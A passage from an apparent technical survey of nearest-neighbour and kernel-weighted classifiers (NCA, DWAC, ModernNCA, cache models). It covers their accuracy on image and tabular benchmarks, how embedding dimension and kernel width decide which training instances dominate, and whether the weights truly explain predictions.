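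Wu and colleagues also tested whether the groups reflect finer distinctions than the training labels. CIFAR-100 has 100 fine classes sorted into 20 coarse ones. They trained an NCA network and a softmax network on the coarse labels only, then predicted fine classes by a vote among the nearest training images, using those images' fine labels. Both networks were about 81.5% accurate on the coarse classes. On the fine classes, the NCA network reached 62.3% and the softmax network 54.2%, or 58.7% with a new linear classifier for the fine labels. On ImageNet, with 127 coarse classes and 1,000 fine ones, the fine-class accuracies were 52.8%, 48.1% and 52.0%, in the same order.

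The NCA network therefore kept distinctions that its labels did not require, such as the colour of a butterfly. Neighbours in such an embedding often resemble the new image in ways a person would recognise, so they are more useful in an explanation. It is less clear that DWAC's embeddings have the same property. Wu and colleagues compare every photograph with the whole training set, so an unusual photograph is always compared with its close matches, which DWAC's small batches rarely contain.

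### Adding an average to a finished network

Instead of choosing between a softmax head and an average, one can use both. Orhan (2018), in *A Simple Cache Model for Image Recognition*, did this with networks that somebody had already trained in the ordinary way. His method passes training images through the network, stores the activity of one or more late layers for each image, and computes a weighted average of their labels for a new image. The final prediction is

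P(y | x) = (1 − λ) P_softmax(y | x) + λ P_average(y | x)

Orhan used the same kernel as Wu and colleagues, but multiplied the similarity by a constant θ instead of dividing it by σ. Orhan chose θ and λ on held-out data and trained nothing else. The table shows error rates in per cent.

| Dataset and network | Softmax | Average alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 7.74 | 11.13 | 7.01 |
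| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-100 | 5.08 | 7.44 | 4.92 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | 32.94 | 38.40 | 29.36 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-100 | 22.62 | 32.74 | 21.95 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 30.98 | 41.24 | 30.42 |

The combination always beat softmax, but the gain was large only for the weaker networks on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet the gain was 0.56 percentage points, or about 140 of the 25,000 test photographs. Orhan found that the gain comes from layers just before the output, which contain information about the class that the output layer has lost. Storing the output layer brought almost no improvement.

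In Orhan's ImageNet experiment, averaging alone was ten points worse than softmax, whereas Wu and colleagues lost less than one point when they replaced softmax with a vote in the same type of network. The experiments differ in several ways. Orhan stored only 275 photographs per class, about 22% of the training set, and in his CIFAR experiments accuracy rose steadily with the number of stored images. He also chose the layer that worked best when averaging was combined with softmax, and he averaged over all the stored photographs instead of the nearest 30. His baseline was also weaker, with an error of 31% against 24%. The ten-point gap is therefore a poor estimate of how much accuracy averaging loses in general.

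The average also made the networks harder to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to an image. Orhan used one standard attack to build such images against a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, and the network classified only 5% of them correctly. With the average added, it classified 73% of the same images correctly. He could not produce a successful attack directly against averaging alone. He tested four attacks on 250 images, and an attack designed for averaging might have worked better.

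The combination explains a prediction less fully than a pure average does. The training images account for only the share λ of each probability, and the rest comes from a softmax head that does not refer to any training images. If λ were 0.3, a list of all the stored images and their weights would explain 30% of the prediction.

Later networks may have less need of the softmax part. Jia, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Nearest Neighbors for Visual Classification*, froze pretrained networks and compared a distance-weighted vote, a linear classifier with a softmax, and a mixture of the two. These are their accuracies on ImageNet, in per cent, for networks pretrained with labels:

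| Network | Vote alone | Linear classifier | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 72.65 | 76.01 | 76.39 |
| Swin-T | 80.06 | 80.98 | 81.23 |
| ViT-B/16 | 77.27 | 75.70 | 77.48 |
| ViT-L/16 | 80.25 | 79.20 | 80.41 |

For the last two networks, both vision transformers, the vote alone beat the linear classifier by more than a point, although nobody had trained them for it. The mixture added only about 0.2 points. For networks pretrained without labels, the linear classifier remained four to six points ahead of the vote. How much accuracy is lost by switching to neighbours therefore depends a good deal on the network and how it was trained, and some networks lose none. Jia and colleagues also used the vote during training, giving more weight to images that the vote misclassified. This raised ViT-B/16 to 78.3% but made little difference for most of the others.

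### ModernNCA

On tabular data, the methods to beat are gradient-boosted decision trees, such as CatBoost and XGBoost, rather than neural networks. They add up the outputs of many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. In *Revisiting Nearest Neighbor for Tabular Data* (2024), Ye, Yin and colleagues started from linear NCA and added modern components one at a time until it could compete with the tree methods. They presented the result, ModernNCA, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

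ModernNCA first uses periodic functions and a small learned layer to turn each numerical column into a longer vector. A network of one or more blocks then computes the embedding, which can have more dimensions than the input, unlike in the linear version in the scikit-learn library. For each training batch of 1,024 rows, the program draws possible neighbours only from a random subset containing between 5% and 60% of the training set. At prediction time, the model takes a weighted average over the whole training set, with weights that decrease with distance, as in the NW head, rather than with squared distance.

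The design is therefore very close to DWAC and the NW head, though Ye and colleagues cite neither. The table compares the main versions.

| Version | Embedding | Objective | Neighbours in training | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberger and colleagues | Linear | Sum | Whole training set | Plain vote of the k nearest |
| Salakhutdinov and Hinton | Deep, 30 numbers | Sum | Batches of 5,000 | Plain vote of the k nearest |
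| DWAC | Deep, usually one number per class | Log | Rest of a small batch | Weighted average of all |
| Wu and colleagues | Deep, 128 numbers | Log | Older embeddings of the whole training set | Weighted vote of the 30 nearest |
| ModernNCA | Deep, any length | Log | Random part of the training set | Weighted average of all |

ModernNCA also handles regression, where it averages numbers instead of class labels. Nadaraya and Watson proposed the estimator for this task.

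### Results on 300 datasets

The benchmark contains 200 classification and 100 regression datasets with between 1,000 and a million rows. Ye and colleagues tuned every method with 100 trials per dataset and then trained it from 15 random starts. They counted a win or a loss only if the difference was significant in a t-test, and a tie otherwise. The table shows the percentages of ModernNCA's wins, ties and losses against each method, together with each method's average rank (lower is better) and average training time.

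| Method | ModernNCA wins | Ties | ModernNCA loses | Average rank | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernNCA | | | | 4.56 | 88 |
| CatBoost | 38 | 27 | 35 | 4.61 | 20 |
| TabR | 41 | 36 | 23 | 5.36 | 173 |
| XGBoost | 49 | 19 | 32 | 5.62 | 5 |
| Perceptron with the same numerical encoding | 57 | 27 | 16 | 6.94 | 43 |
| Plain multilayer perceptron | 61 | 23 | 15 | 7.53 | 30 |

ModernNCA and CatBoost perform almost equally well. ModernNCA won on 114 datasets and lost on 105, a difference that chance could easily produce. It did slightly better in classification and slightly worse in regression. CatBoost trained about four times as fast and used a fifth of the memory.

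A multilayer perceptron is a plain network with an ordinary output layer. The version with the same numerical encoding as ModernNCA is the fairer comparison, because the encoding helps any network. Against that version, ModernNCA won on 57% of the datasets and lost on 16%. These results seem more favourable to averaging than DWAC's 2019 results on tabular data. DWAC's tiny tabular networks and small batches could explain the difference, as could ModernNCA's 100 tuning trials.

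TabR also looks up nearest neighbours in a learned embedding, but it passes their labels and their differences from the new row through further layers, adds the result to the new row's own representation, and predicts from the sum. These extra layers make TabR harder to interpret, because its attention weights are not the neighbours' shares of the prediction. They also did not make it more accurate on these datasets. ModernNCA beat TabR on 123 datasets, lost to it on 69, and trained in half the time.

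### Which changes helped

Ye and colleagues used 45 datasets, 27 of them for classification, to find out where the improvement came from. They report the average rank of each variant in a comparison. Ranks don't measure the size of a difference, so a clear difference in rank can correspond to a tiny difference in accuracy.

The tabular experiments began with linear NCA, whose average rank improved from 4.40 to 2.96 in four steps. Allowing more dimensions helped most (4.40 to 3.71), followed by replacing the optimiser with stochastic gradient descent (3.71 to 3.30). Switching from the sum to the log objective helped only slightly (3.30 to 3.19). Predicting with the weighted average instead of a plain vote improved the rank to 2.96, about level with a multilayer perceptron at 3.00. This last gain supports using the same average in training and prediction, at least for the linear version.

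With the deep network, the choice of objective mattered more. Among four losses, the log form had an average rank of 2.07 in classification, compared with 2.52 for the sum. This contradicts what Salakhutdinov and Hinton found on handwritten digits. The number of outliers may be part of the reason, but so much else changed between 2007 and 2024 that it is hard to tell.

In classification, plain distance had an average rank of 2.59 (lower is better) and squared distance, which DWAC uses, had 2.63, so the choice between them hardly matters for a network that can adapt its embedding. Cosine similarity, which Wu and colleagues chose, was clearly better at 2.11, but it lost this advantage in regression.

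Randomly drawing 30% to 50% of the training set as neighbours for each batch saved time and gave better results than using all of it. Ye and colleagues think that the varying neighbours make training harder and the embedding more robust. Sampling a fixed share of each class, which guarantees that no class is missing, was worse than sampling at random (2.23 against 1.87). Favouring nearby rows slowed training down and made almost no difference in accuracy. These results don't justify DWAC's small batches, because 30% of a table with 10,000 training rows is still 3,000 neighbours.

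### Newer rivals

Ye and colleagues compared ModernNCA with 20 other methods, none of which was a tabular foundation model. Such models learn from many other tables in advance and can classify a new one without further training. The results on the 300 datasets therefore show that ModernNCA was among the best methods in 2024 that learn each table from scratch, but not how it ranks against the foundation models of 2025 and 2026. Some caution is also warranted because members of the same group made the benchmark, although they did not make it for ModernNCA alone.

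Studies from 2025 also found two weaknesses in ModernNCA, which Ye and colleagues acknowledge. It performed poorly on tables whose contents change over time, where the nearest rows may be out of date. Choosing the validation data at random, rather than using the most recent rows, made it competitive again, and adding information about time helped further. It also performs poorly on tables with far more columns than rows, as in genetics, because distances become less reliable.

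KernelICL, the model by Miftachov and colleagues, combines a foundation model with weighted averaging, so a user can benefit from pretraining and still see the weight of every training row.

### Neighbours on display

The experiments on NCA and its descendants by Goldberger, Wu, Orhan, Ye and their colleagues measured accuracy, robustness and the structure of the embedding, but not whether the weights help anyone understand or anticipate a prediction. Wu and colleagues came closest by showing the five nearest photographs for eight ImageNet pictures, next to the five that a softmax network would have retrieved. Four of the eight examples are failures. They attribute such errors to scenes with several objects and to classes that are hard to tell apart.

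The pictures make these diagnoses plausible, but Wu and colleagues did not test them, for example by cropping a scene to one object and seeing whether its neighbours changed. Ye and colleagues printed no neighbours for ModernNCA. They instead show two-dimensional maps of the embeddings, in which members of one class form several clusters. These clusters are consistent with the idea that a row's neighbours share more with it than a label, but t-SNE, the mapping technique, can also create clusters that are not in the data.

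## How embedding dimension and kernel width decide which instances dominate

A weighted average over 50,000 training instances can depend almost entirely on the nearest one, on a few hundred, or on nearly all of them, depending on how much their squared distances differ relative to the kernel width. These differences usually grow with the embedding dimension, so a 2-dimensional and a 128-dimensional embedding can produce very different explanations at the same width.

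### One set of distances at three widths

The ratio between two kernel weights is exp(−Δ/(2σ)), where Δ is the difference between the two squared distances. In the example with six training instances, the nearest instance is a B at a squared distance of 0.2 and the next is an A at 0.7, so Δ is 0.5. The B has 1.6 times the weight of the A when σ is 1/2, 12 times when σ is 0.1, and 1.05 times when σ is 5.

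| Kernel width σ | Share of the nearest instance | Probability of B | Probability of A | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 5.9 |

The predicted class changes from B to A when σ passes about 0.27, although the instances stay in the same positions. At the narrowest width, the classifier practically copies the label of the nearest instance. The new input has little effect on the prediction at the widest width, where the probability of A is close to 4/6, the share of A in the training set.

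### A network in training sets its own width

Multiplying every embedding by a constant s multiplies every squared distance by s², and

exp(−s²d² / (2σ)) = exp(−d² / (2(σ/s²)))

Multiplying the embedding by s therefore has the same effect as dividing the kernel width by s². Multiplying it by √5, or about 2.2, turns the second row of the table into the first, and DWAC's last linear layer can do this by itself. Card and colleagues could therefore fix σ at 1/2 without restricting the model much.

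The NW head and ModernNCA use plain rather than squared distances, so multiplying the embedding by s has the same effect as dividing the kernel width by s. Ye and colleagues end ModernNCA's network with batch normalisation, which gives every coordinate a standard spread. If this step also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, as it usually does, the network can still adjust the scale.

The loss determines which way the scale moves. For one training instance, let p be the probability of the correct label. Let D₁ be the average squared distance to the instances with that label, using their kernel weights, and D₂ the same average for all other instances. With σ = 1/2, the derivative of DWAC's loss with respect to s², taken at s = 1, is

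(1 − p)(D₁ − D₂)

Enlarging the embedding lowers the loss if the wrong classes are farther away on average, and shrinking it lowers the loss if they are closer. If the new input in the six-instance example were a training instance of class A, D₁ would be 0.89 and D₂ would be 0.36, so shrinking the embedding, which amounts to widening the kernel, would lower the loss on that instance. If its label were B, narrowing the kernel would lower the loss instead.

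Training balances these pressures over the whole dataset. But once a network separates the training classes well, enlarging the embedding lowers the loss on nearly all instances, and the embedding can keep growing until something limits it, such as early stopping or a penalty on large coefficients. The final width therefore depends partly on when training ended.

Once training ends and the embeddings are fixed, changing σ changes the probabilities and sometimes the labels. Temperature scaling of the NW head uses this effect. It improved calibration, which suggests that training had not found the best kernel width for probabilities.

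### Counting instances around a central input

A simple model shows how strongly the number of dimensions matters. Suppose n embeddings follow a standard Gaussian in h dimensions, so each coordinate is independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The new input lies at the centre, and σ is 1/2, so each kernel weight is exp(−d²).

The effective number of instances equals the square of the sum of the kernel weights, divided by the sum of their squares. If n is large, one can replace each sum by n times an average. For a single coordinate z, the average of exp(−z²) is 1/√3 and the average of exp(−2z²) is 1/√5. The coordinates are independent, so the averages for h dimensions are these numbers to the power h. This gives

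(n · 3^(−h/2))² / (n · 5^(−h/2)) = n(5/9)^(h/2)

Each added dimension reduces the effective number of instances by about a quarter. For a kernel of any width σ, the same derivation gives an effective number of n(1 − 1/(1 + σ)²)^(h/2), which can be solved for the width needed to offset the added dimensions. The table uses n = 50,000.

| Dimensions | Effective number at σ = 1/2 | Width needed for an effective number of 25,000 |
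|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27,800 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 2,600 | 1.8 |
| 128 | about 1.7 | 8.6 |

At 128 dimensions the formula gives an effective number of about 2 × 10^(−12), but an effective number cannot be below one, so the entry of 1.7 needs a separate calculation. The formula fails because its averages come almost entirely from points much closer to the centre than any the dataset is likely to contain. Most of the average kernel weight comes from points at a squared distance of around 43, but among 50,000 points the smallest squared distance is typically about 71, and the average is 128.

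Just beyond the nearest instance, increasing the squared distance by one unit raises the number of instances found so far by about half, while the kernel weight falls to 37% of its previous value. The additional instances are too few to make up for their lower weights, so the nearest instance has more than half of the total weight on average. Over many random datasets, the sum of the squared normalised weights averages about 0.6, which corresponds to an effective number of 1.7 instances.

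The effective number of instances is also highest for an input at the centre of the cloud. A typical input from the same cloud lies at a squared distance of h from the centre, which multiplies the effective number by exp(−4h/15). In ten dimensions, this reduces it from 2,600 to about 180.

Squared distances from the centre vary more as the number of dimensions grows, but plain distances still vary by only about 0.7. With a kernel of exp(−d), the effective number of instances would be around 30,000 in both 10 and 128 dimensions. The NW head uses such a kernel with 128 coordinates. Standard Gaussian embeddings there would have to be scaled up by a factor of about seven before a few images began to dominate. An embedding with more dimensions therefore may not give an explanation with fewer instances, although training sets the scale of the embeddings and may well make it larger.

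### When a few instances take over

Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan explain more generally how the number of contributing instances drops from many to a few. They use the random energy model from physics, which describes a system with a huge number of possible states, each with a random energy. The probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy, just as a kernel weight falls with squared distance. Narrowing the kernel is like cooling the system, which settles into a few of its lowest-energy states below a certain temperature.

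Their training inputs lie on a sphere of radius √h, and the kernel weight is exp(β x·xᵢ). The squared distance between two points on this sphere is 2h − 2x·xᵢ, so this weight equals DWAC's kernel with β = 1/σ, apart from a factor that normalisation removes. DWAC's fixed width therefore corresponds to β = 2. As before, α is ln(n)/h, where n is the number of training points.

The threshold follows from a competition between numbers and weights:

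1. Let r be the cosine of the angle between the new input and a training point. The number of points with a cosine near r is roughly n(1 − r²)^(h/2), which falls quickly as r approaches 1.
2. Each of these points has a kernel weight of exp(βhr), which rises with r.
3. The product of the two is largest where r/(1 − r²) = β. If the dataset contains points at that cosine, they supply most of the weight, and there are many of them.
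4. The largest cosine that one can expect to find among n points is √(1 − e^(−2α)). If the product would peak beyond it, there are no points at the peak, and the few nearest ones dominate.

Setting the peak equal to the largest available cosine gives the threshold

β_c = e^(2α) √(1 − e^(−2α))

Many points contribute when β is below β_c, and only a few when it is above. Physicists call the second state condensed.

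With 50,000 training points, β_c is about 8.2 in 10 dimensions and 0.47 in 128, so the threshold kernel widths are 0.12 and 2.1. DWAC's width of 1/2 is well above the threshold in 10 dimensions and well below it in 128, and equals it at about 23 dimensions. In 10 dimensions, the product peaks at a cosine of 0.78, where there are about 450 points. This roughly agrees with the effective number of 180 for a typical input in the Gaussian cloud. In 128 dimensions, we would need about 10^26 training points to find one at that cosine, and the nearest of 50,000 has a cosine of about 0.39.

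Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan simulated both states with α = 0.1, where the threshold is about β = 0.52. With a wide kernel (β = 0.1), the variation in predictions between random training sets shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as expected for an average over many points. With a narrow kernel (β = 1), it shrank much more slowly, on the order of 1/√h. The difference is large because the number of points, n, grows exponentially with the dimension, h, in these simulations. In the condensed state, a new training sample replaces the few instances that matter, which changes both the prediction and the list of instances that explains it.

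A training instance that is fed back to the classifier and included in its own average has a cosine of 1 with itself and a kernel weight of exp(βh). By the same approximations, with 50,000 points and σ = 1/2, this weight exceeds the combined weight of all the other instances from about 12 dimensions upwards. Between 12 and 23 dimensions, then, the prediction for a new input would depend on many instances, while the prediction for a training instance would depend mostly on its own label. Anyone testing explanations on training data should leave each instance out of its own average, or the classifier will seem to rely on far fewer instances than it does.

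These thresholds are exact only as the dimension goes to infinity, and ten dimensions is far from that limit. The theory also assumes that points lie evenly over the sphere, independently of their labels, whereas a trained network gathers each class into one or more clusters. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan expect uneven data to shift the threshold because some regions become denser. The figure of 23 dimensions is therefore a poor guide to any particular trained classifier. Within a cluster, which instances dominate should still depend on both their number and their weights, but the relevant dimension is the number of directions in which the cluster spreads, which can be far smaller than the embedding dimension.

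### When a class shrinks to a point

Clusters can also become so tight that the differences between their members no longer matter. If training mapped all members of a class to one point, they would be equally far from any new input and would have equal weights at every kernel width. The probability of class k, with nₖ members at a common distance dₖ, would be

nₖ exp(−dₖ²/(2σ)) / Σⱼ nⱼ exp(−dⱼ²/(2σ))

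The width would still affect how confident the prediction is, but it could no longer favour one member of a class over another.

A class doesn't have to contract completely for this to happen. Suppose the roughly 5,400 boots in Fashion-MNIST form a Gaussian cluster in ten dimensions, centred on the new boot. With σ = 1/2 and a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension, the effective number of boots would be about 290. It would rise to about 3,000 at a standard deviation of 0.5, and to 5,390 at 0.1.

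Papyan, Han and Donoho described this contraction for softmax heads in 2020 and called it neural collapse. They kept training standard image networks after the training error had reached zero, and the embeddings of each class drew together around the class average. DWAC's training stops early, so its embeddings may not contract as much.

The NCA loss may also slow the contraction of a class without preventing it. The pull of 1 − p on an instance from its own class almost vanishes once the correct label has a probability p of 0.99, however scattered the class may be. But the gradient of the softmax loss also fades as p approaches 1, and prolonged training still produced collapse.

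Ye and colleagues provide some evidence that training for complete collapse hurts accuracy on tabular data. They tried four losses in ModernNCA. One of them, MCML, compares each instance's weights with an ideal in which every member of its own class has equal weight and all other instances have none, which only a complete collapse can satisfy. MCML had the worst average rank of the four in classification, 3.07, against 2.07 for the log form of the NCA loss.

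They also mapped the embeddings of a network trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls instances of the same class together within each batch. This network often placed a class in a single cluster, while ModernNCA divided classes into several. The difference fits the argument that small batches favour compact classes, since ModernNCA compares each row with a much larger sample. But the two methods also differed in their loss and prediction rule, and these maps too came from t-SNE. The contrastive network predicted about as well as the improved linear NCA, whose average rank on the 300 datasets was 6.30, compared with 4.56 for ModernNCA.

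For images, the evidence on how tightly classes contract is mixed. The NW head works well with one centre per class, which suggests compact classes. But the network that Wu and colleagues trained on coarse labels could still tell the fine classes apart, so it can't have collapsed the coarse ones completely. Measuring the contraction in a DWAC would only require comparing within-class distances with the kernel width, but Card and colleagues don't report this.

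### Accuracy with shorter and longer embeddings

Card and colleagues varied the length of the embedding on Fashion-MNIST, which has ten clothing classes. They report that fewer than ten coordinates often give the same accuracy, but that going down to two reduced it slightly. They did not test embeddings as long as the NW head's 128 coordinates, where the theory predicts the largest change in the weights. They also measured only accuracy, and two embeddings could be equally accurate even if one's predictions depended on thousands of pictures and the other's on a handful.

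A plot of a two-dimensional embedding shows exactly the distances that determine the weights, whereas plotting a higher-dimensional embedding requires a method such as t-SNE, which distorts distances. On the Fashion-MNIST plot, the different kinds of footwear lie close together, and shirts lie in the middle, near T-shirts and pullovers. A user could see that a new picture lies on the border between shirts and pullovers, which a list of the five nearest pictures might not reveal.

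In the map of the Amazon reviews, the ratings run gradually from one star to five. The loss treats the five ratings as unrelated categories, so the order must come from the review text. In such an embedding, a three-star review has two-star and four-star reviews as neighbours, and a wide kernel mixes their labels into the prediction. This could partly explain why the nearest reviews alone often give a different label from the full average on this dataset. However, the map comes from a separate two-dimensional model, while the figures for how often the two labels agree come from a five-dimensional one.

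Ye and colleagues found that linear NCA improved on tabular data when its embedding could have more dimensions than the table had columns. They attribute the improvement to easier optimisation and better generalisation. The extra dimensions don't make new distances possible, because if a matrix A maps x to Ax, the squared distance between two rows depends only on AᵀA, and a square matrix can produce every AᵀA that a taller one can. The extra dimensions also don't give the data new directions to spread in, since the embeddings of a table with 20 columns still lie in a space of at most 20 dimensions. The h in the formulas above should therefore be the number of directions that the data fill, which can be much smaller than the number of coordinates.

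None of the papers cited here reports the effective number of instances in a trained classifier. For DWAC, the closest evidence is Card and colleagues' remark that settling a label usually takes a substantial proportion of the training set. If a few neighbours had nearly all the weight, they would usually settle the label by themselves, so the DWAC models in those experiments probably averaged over many instances for most inputs. This agrees with the Gaussian calculation for ten dimensions or fewer, but partly collapsed classes would produce the same result.

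### Choosing a width after training

The effective number also measures how much a prediction owes to chance. Suppose that every instance near the new input has the same probability p of belonging to class A, and that their labels are independent. The weighted average then has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p) / n_eff)

where n_eff is the effective number. With p = 0.5, this is 0.25 for an effective number of four and 0.01 for 2,500. A wider kernel reduces this variation, but it also brings in instances from farther away, where p may be different.

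DWAC learns its scale from small batches but predicts from the whole training set. In a batch of 128, each instance has 127 possible neighbours, and in the Gaussian model with ten dimensions, a central instance would draw on about seven of them. With the same embedding and σ, a prediction from Fashion-MNIST's 54,000 training images would draw on about 2,900. Averaging over so many instances leaves very little chance variation, so a narrower kernel could trade some of that stability for greater weight on the instances closest to the new input. Predictions might then be more accurate, and explanations would certainly be shorter. Testing this would require only the stored embeddings and some held-out data, but Card and colleagues report results only for the fixed width.

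A kernel that is too narrow may be safer than one that is too wide. Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025), in *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators*, proved a similar result for a different kernel, which gives an instance at distance d the weight 1/d^γ. A larger γ favours the nearest instances more, as a narrower width does. A training instance always gets its own label back, because its weight is infinite at distance zero. Scaling up the embedding multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which normalisation removes, so a network could not adjust this kernel by rescaling the embedding.

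The result depends on how γ compares with the dimension D of the data. If instances lie evenly around the new input, the distance to the i-th nearest is proportional to i^(1/D), so its weight is proportional to i^(−γ/D). The table shows three cases. The effective numbers are for 50,000 instances and ignore chance variation in the distances. In the last column, an instance's true class is its class before random errors flip some of the labels.

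| Exponent | Weight of the i-th nearest | Effective number | Errors against the true class with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 2D | 1/i² | 2.5 | Roughly in proportion to label noise, or less |
| γ = D | 1/i | 79 | None |
| γ = D/2 | 1/√i | 17,000 | Can be large even with almost no label noise |

When γ is larger than D, the weights fall so quickly with distance that a fixed number of neighbours determines the label, however large the dataset. A mislabelled instance then causes errors only nearby. When γ is smaller than D, distant instances have so much combined weight that a large class can outweigh a small one even in the middle of the small one's region.

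Barzilai and colleagues demonstrated this with 2,000 points on a line, 10% in a group labelled −1 and the rest in a separate group labelled +1. They then flipped some labels at random. With exponents below 1, the dimension of a line, the error quickly reached 10% at every noise level, meaning that the classifier got the whole smaller group wrong. With exponents above 1, the error rose gradually and depended on the share of flipped labels. In a second experiment, the points lay on the surface of a sphere in three-dimensional space, and the best exponent was 2, the dimension of the surface. They suggest overestimating the dimension when it is unknown.

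The proofs do not cover DWAC's Gaussian kernel or a learned embedding, but the example with the wide-legged trousers showed that distant instances can outweigh near ones there too. A wide kernel does the most harm to predictions for rare kinds of input. The advice to err on the narrow side applies only to choosing a label, because a very narrow kernel gives probabilities close to 0 or 1, which are of little use for judging the risk of an error.

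Murali and colleagues derived an error bound in which narrowing the kernel shrinks one term and increases another. Halving the kernel width λ halves the first term, Lλ. If the instances are spread evenly in D dimensions, halving λ also divides the total kernel weight κ by about 2^D, which multiplies the second term by roughly 2^(D/2). That factor is 2 in two dimensions and 32 in ten, so the bound can be very sensitive to kernel width when the embedding has many dimensions.

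The second term is often larger than it needs to be. The proof first obtains a limit that depends on the sum of the squared kernel weights, then replaces this sum with κ, which is at least as large because no kernel weight exceeds 1. If 1,000 neighbours each have a kernel weight of 0.1, κ is 100 and the sum of squares is 10. Keeping the sum of squares would then make the second term about three times smaller, apart from a logarithmic factor. The limit with squared weights depends on the square root of their sum divided by κ, which equals 1/√n_eff, the quantity that also appears in the formula for chance variation.

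Their cut-off at the distance λ also limits the number of instances an explanation has to list. For kernels that never reach zero, such as the Gaussian, Murali and colleagues derive a weaker limit, but warn that it can become far too conservative in large datasets, where distant instances greatly outnumber near ones. DWAC could cut off its weights in the same way, but it might then find no instances near an unusual input.

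In practice, the exact width may matter less than these formulas suggest. Murali and colleagues trained their classifier on 30,000 handwritten digits from MNIST with seven kernel shapes, and searched for the width that gave each shape the best combination of accuracy and narrow error limits. This search improved the score moderately at best, and the shapes differed only marginally. The classifier measured distances between raw pixels, whose scale is fixed, and used a width of 7.5 for the digits and 0.75 for the heartbeat recordings. A trained embedding has already adapted its scale to the kernel, so adjusting the width afterwards may improve accuracy even less, though it could still shorten the explanations considerably.

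## Tests of whether weighted training instances explain a prediction

At any kernel width, the normalised weights of an averaging classifier add up exactly to its prediction. A short list of neighbours may leave out most of the sum, but the full list is the complete calculation, so no second method is needed to reconstruct it. This is the best argument for treating the weights as an explanation, and Card and colleagues base their claim of transparency on it.

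### An exact sum

Anyone who has the embeddings and the labels can repeat the sum, so a supplier can't present a flattering list of training instances that played no part in the decision. The weights can also be used to answer some what-if questions exactly. If the embeddings stay fixed, changing the label of one training instance moves exactly its normalised weight from the old class to the new one. In the example with six training instances, relabelling the nearest B as an A would raise the probability of A from 0.62 to 0.98. In a trained softmax network, relabelling an input's nearest neighbours would not change the prediction.

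Exactness alone doesn't make a sum informative, though. A softmax score is also an exact sum, with one term for each coordinate of the embedding, and a list of 128 such terms would help nobody. Under some conditions, it is even an exact sum over training instances. Suppose that training minimises the average loss plus a penalty of (λ/2)‖uₖ‖² on the coefficients of each class k, and that it reaches a point where the gradient is zero. Setting the derivative with respect to uₖ to zero gives

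uₖ = (1/(λn)) Σᵢ (1(yᵢ = k) − pᵢₖ) f(xᵢ)

where pᵢₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k for training instance i. Taking the product with f(x) turns the score, apart from the constant bₖ, into a sum with one term per training instance. Yeh and colleagues built an explanation method on this identity in 2018.

Training usually stops before the gradient is exactly zero, so the identity is only approximate in practice, while DWAC's sum is exact at any stage of training. The softmax terms are also harder to interpret, because they can be negative and their size depends on how badly the network fits each training instance as well as on how similar that instance is to the new input.

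Card and colleagues suggest that if the training data are private, an explanation could contain only weights and labels. A reader could then check the sum exactly and see how unusual the input is, but would not know what the highly weighted instances have in common with it. The explanation becomes useful when someone looks at the instances and draws correct conclusions from them, and this can go wrong in several ways.

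### Why two inputs are close

Card and colleagues concede that the weights don't show which features led the model to place two inputs close together. They partly address this by building the classifier on a network that is itself easier to interpret. Their text model computes a vector for each position in a text from a window of five words, then takes a sum of these vectors weighted by attention. A user could then look at the attention weights of the new text and its neighbours.

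How much would this add? Let vₜ be the vector at position t after the last linear layer and qₜ its attention weight, and assume that the attention weights of each text sum to one. The embedding is the weighted average of the vₜ, plus a constant that cancels in distances. With a prime for the training text, the squared distance between the two embeddings is

d² = Σₜ Σₛ qₜ q′ₛ ‖vₜ − v′ₛ‖² − V − V′

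Here V is the spread of the new text's vectors around their average, Σₜ qₜ ‖vₜ − v̄‖², and V′ is the same quantity for the training text. The double sum compares every position in one text with every position in the other. Attention weights determine how much each comparison counts but don't show which positions match.

Two texts can have the same embedding when none of their positions match. Suppose the vectors have one coordinate. The new text has two positions with values 0 and 4 and equal attention, and both positions of the training text have value 2. Every position in one text is then 2 away from every position in the other, but both averages are 2, so the distance is zero and the kernel weight is 1, the highest possible. High attention to the word "data" in both the web-page question and its Matlab neighbour would therefore be consistent with the guess that this word made their embeddings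 close, but would not confirm it. Printing the largest terms of the double sum, or deleting the word and recomputing the weight, would be more informative.

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, present two image classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, that show users training images with the matching patches marked. Both divide each image into a grid of 49 patches. They first select 50 training images by nearest-neighbour search with a ResNet-50 embedding, then rerank them by the similarity of five pairs of patches. The prediction is the most common class among the top 20. The two classifiers differ in how they find the pairs.

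One example is an image of an ibex in front of a cloudy sky. Plain nearest neighbours labelled it "parachute" because the most similar training images showed parachutes against blue sky and clouds. CHM-Corr mostly matched parts of the animal and labelled it correctly. This way of comparing images loses little accuracy. On ImageNet, EMD-Corr was right 74.9% of the time and CHM-Corr 74.4%, compared with 74.8% for plain nearest neighbours and 76.1% for the softmax network.

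Marked patches show where the network found a similarity, but not what the similarity is. Nguyen and colleagues also tried replacing the patches the program chose with five body parts used in bird guides, such as the beak and the tail. Accuracy on bird species fell from 83.3% to 81.5%, and rose only to 82.3% with 15 body parts. Some of the useful patches therefore probably lie outside the parts an expert would examine, and marking a patch of background does not tell a user why it helped.

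### Removing an instance and retraining without it

A training instance affects a prediction both through its weight in the average and through its influence, during training, on the embedding from which all the weights are computed. Removing it from the average removes only the first effect. Measuring its whole effect would require retraining the network without it.

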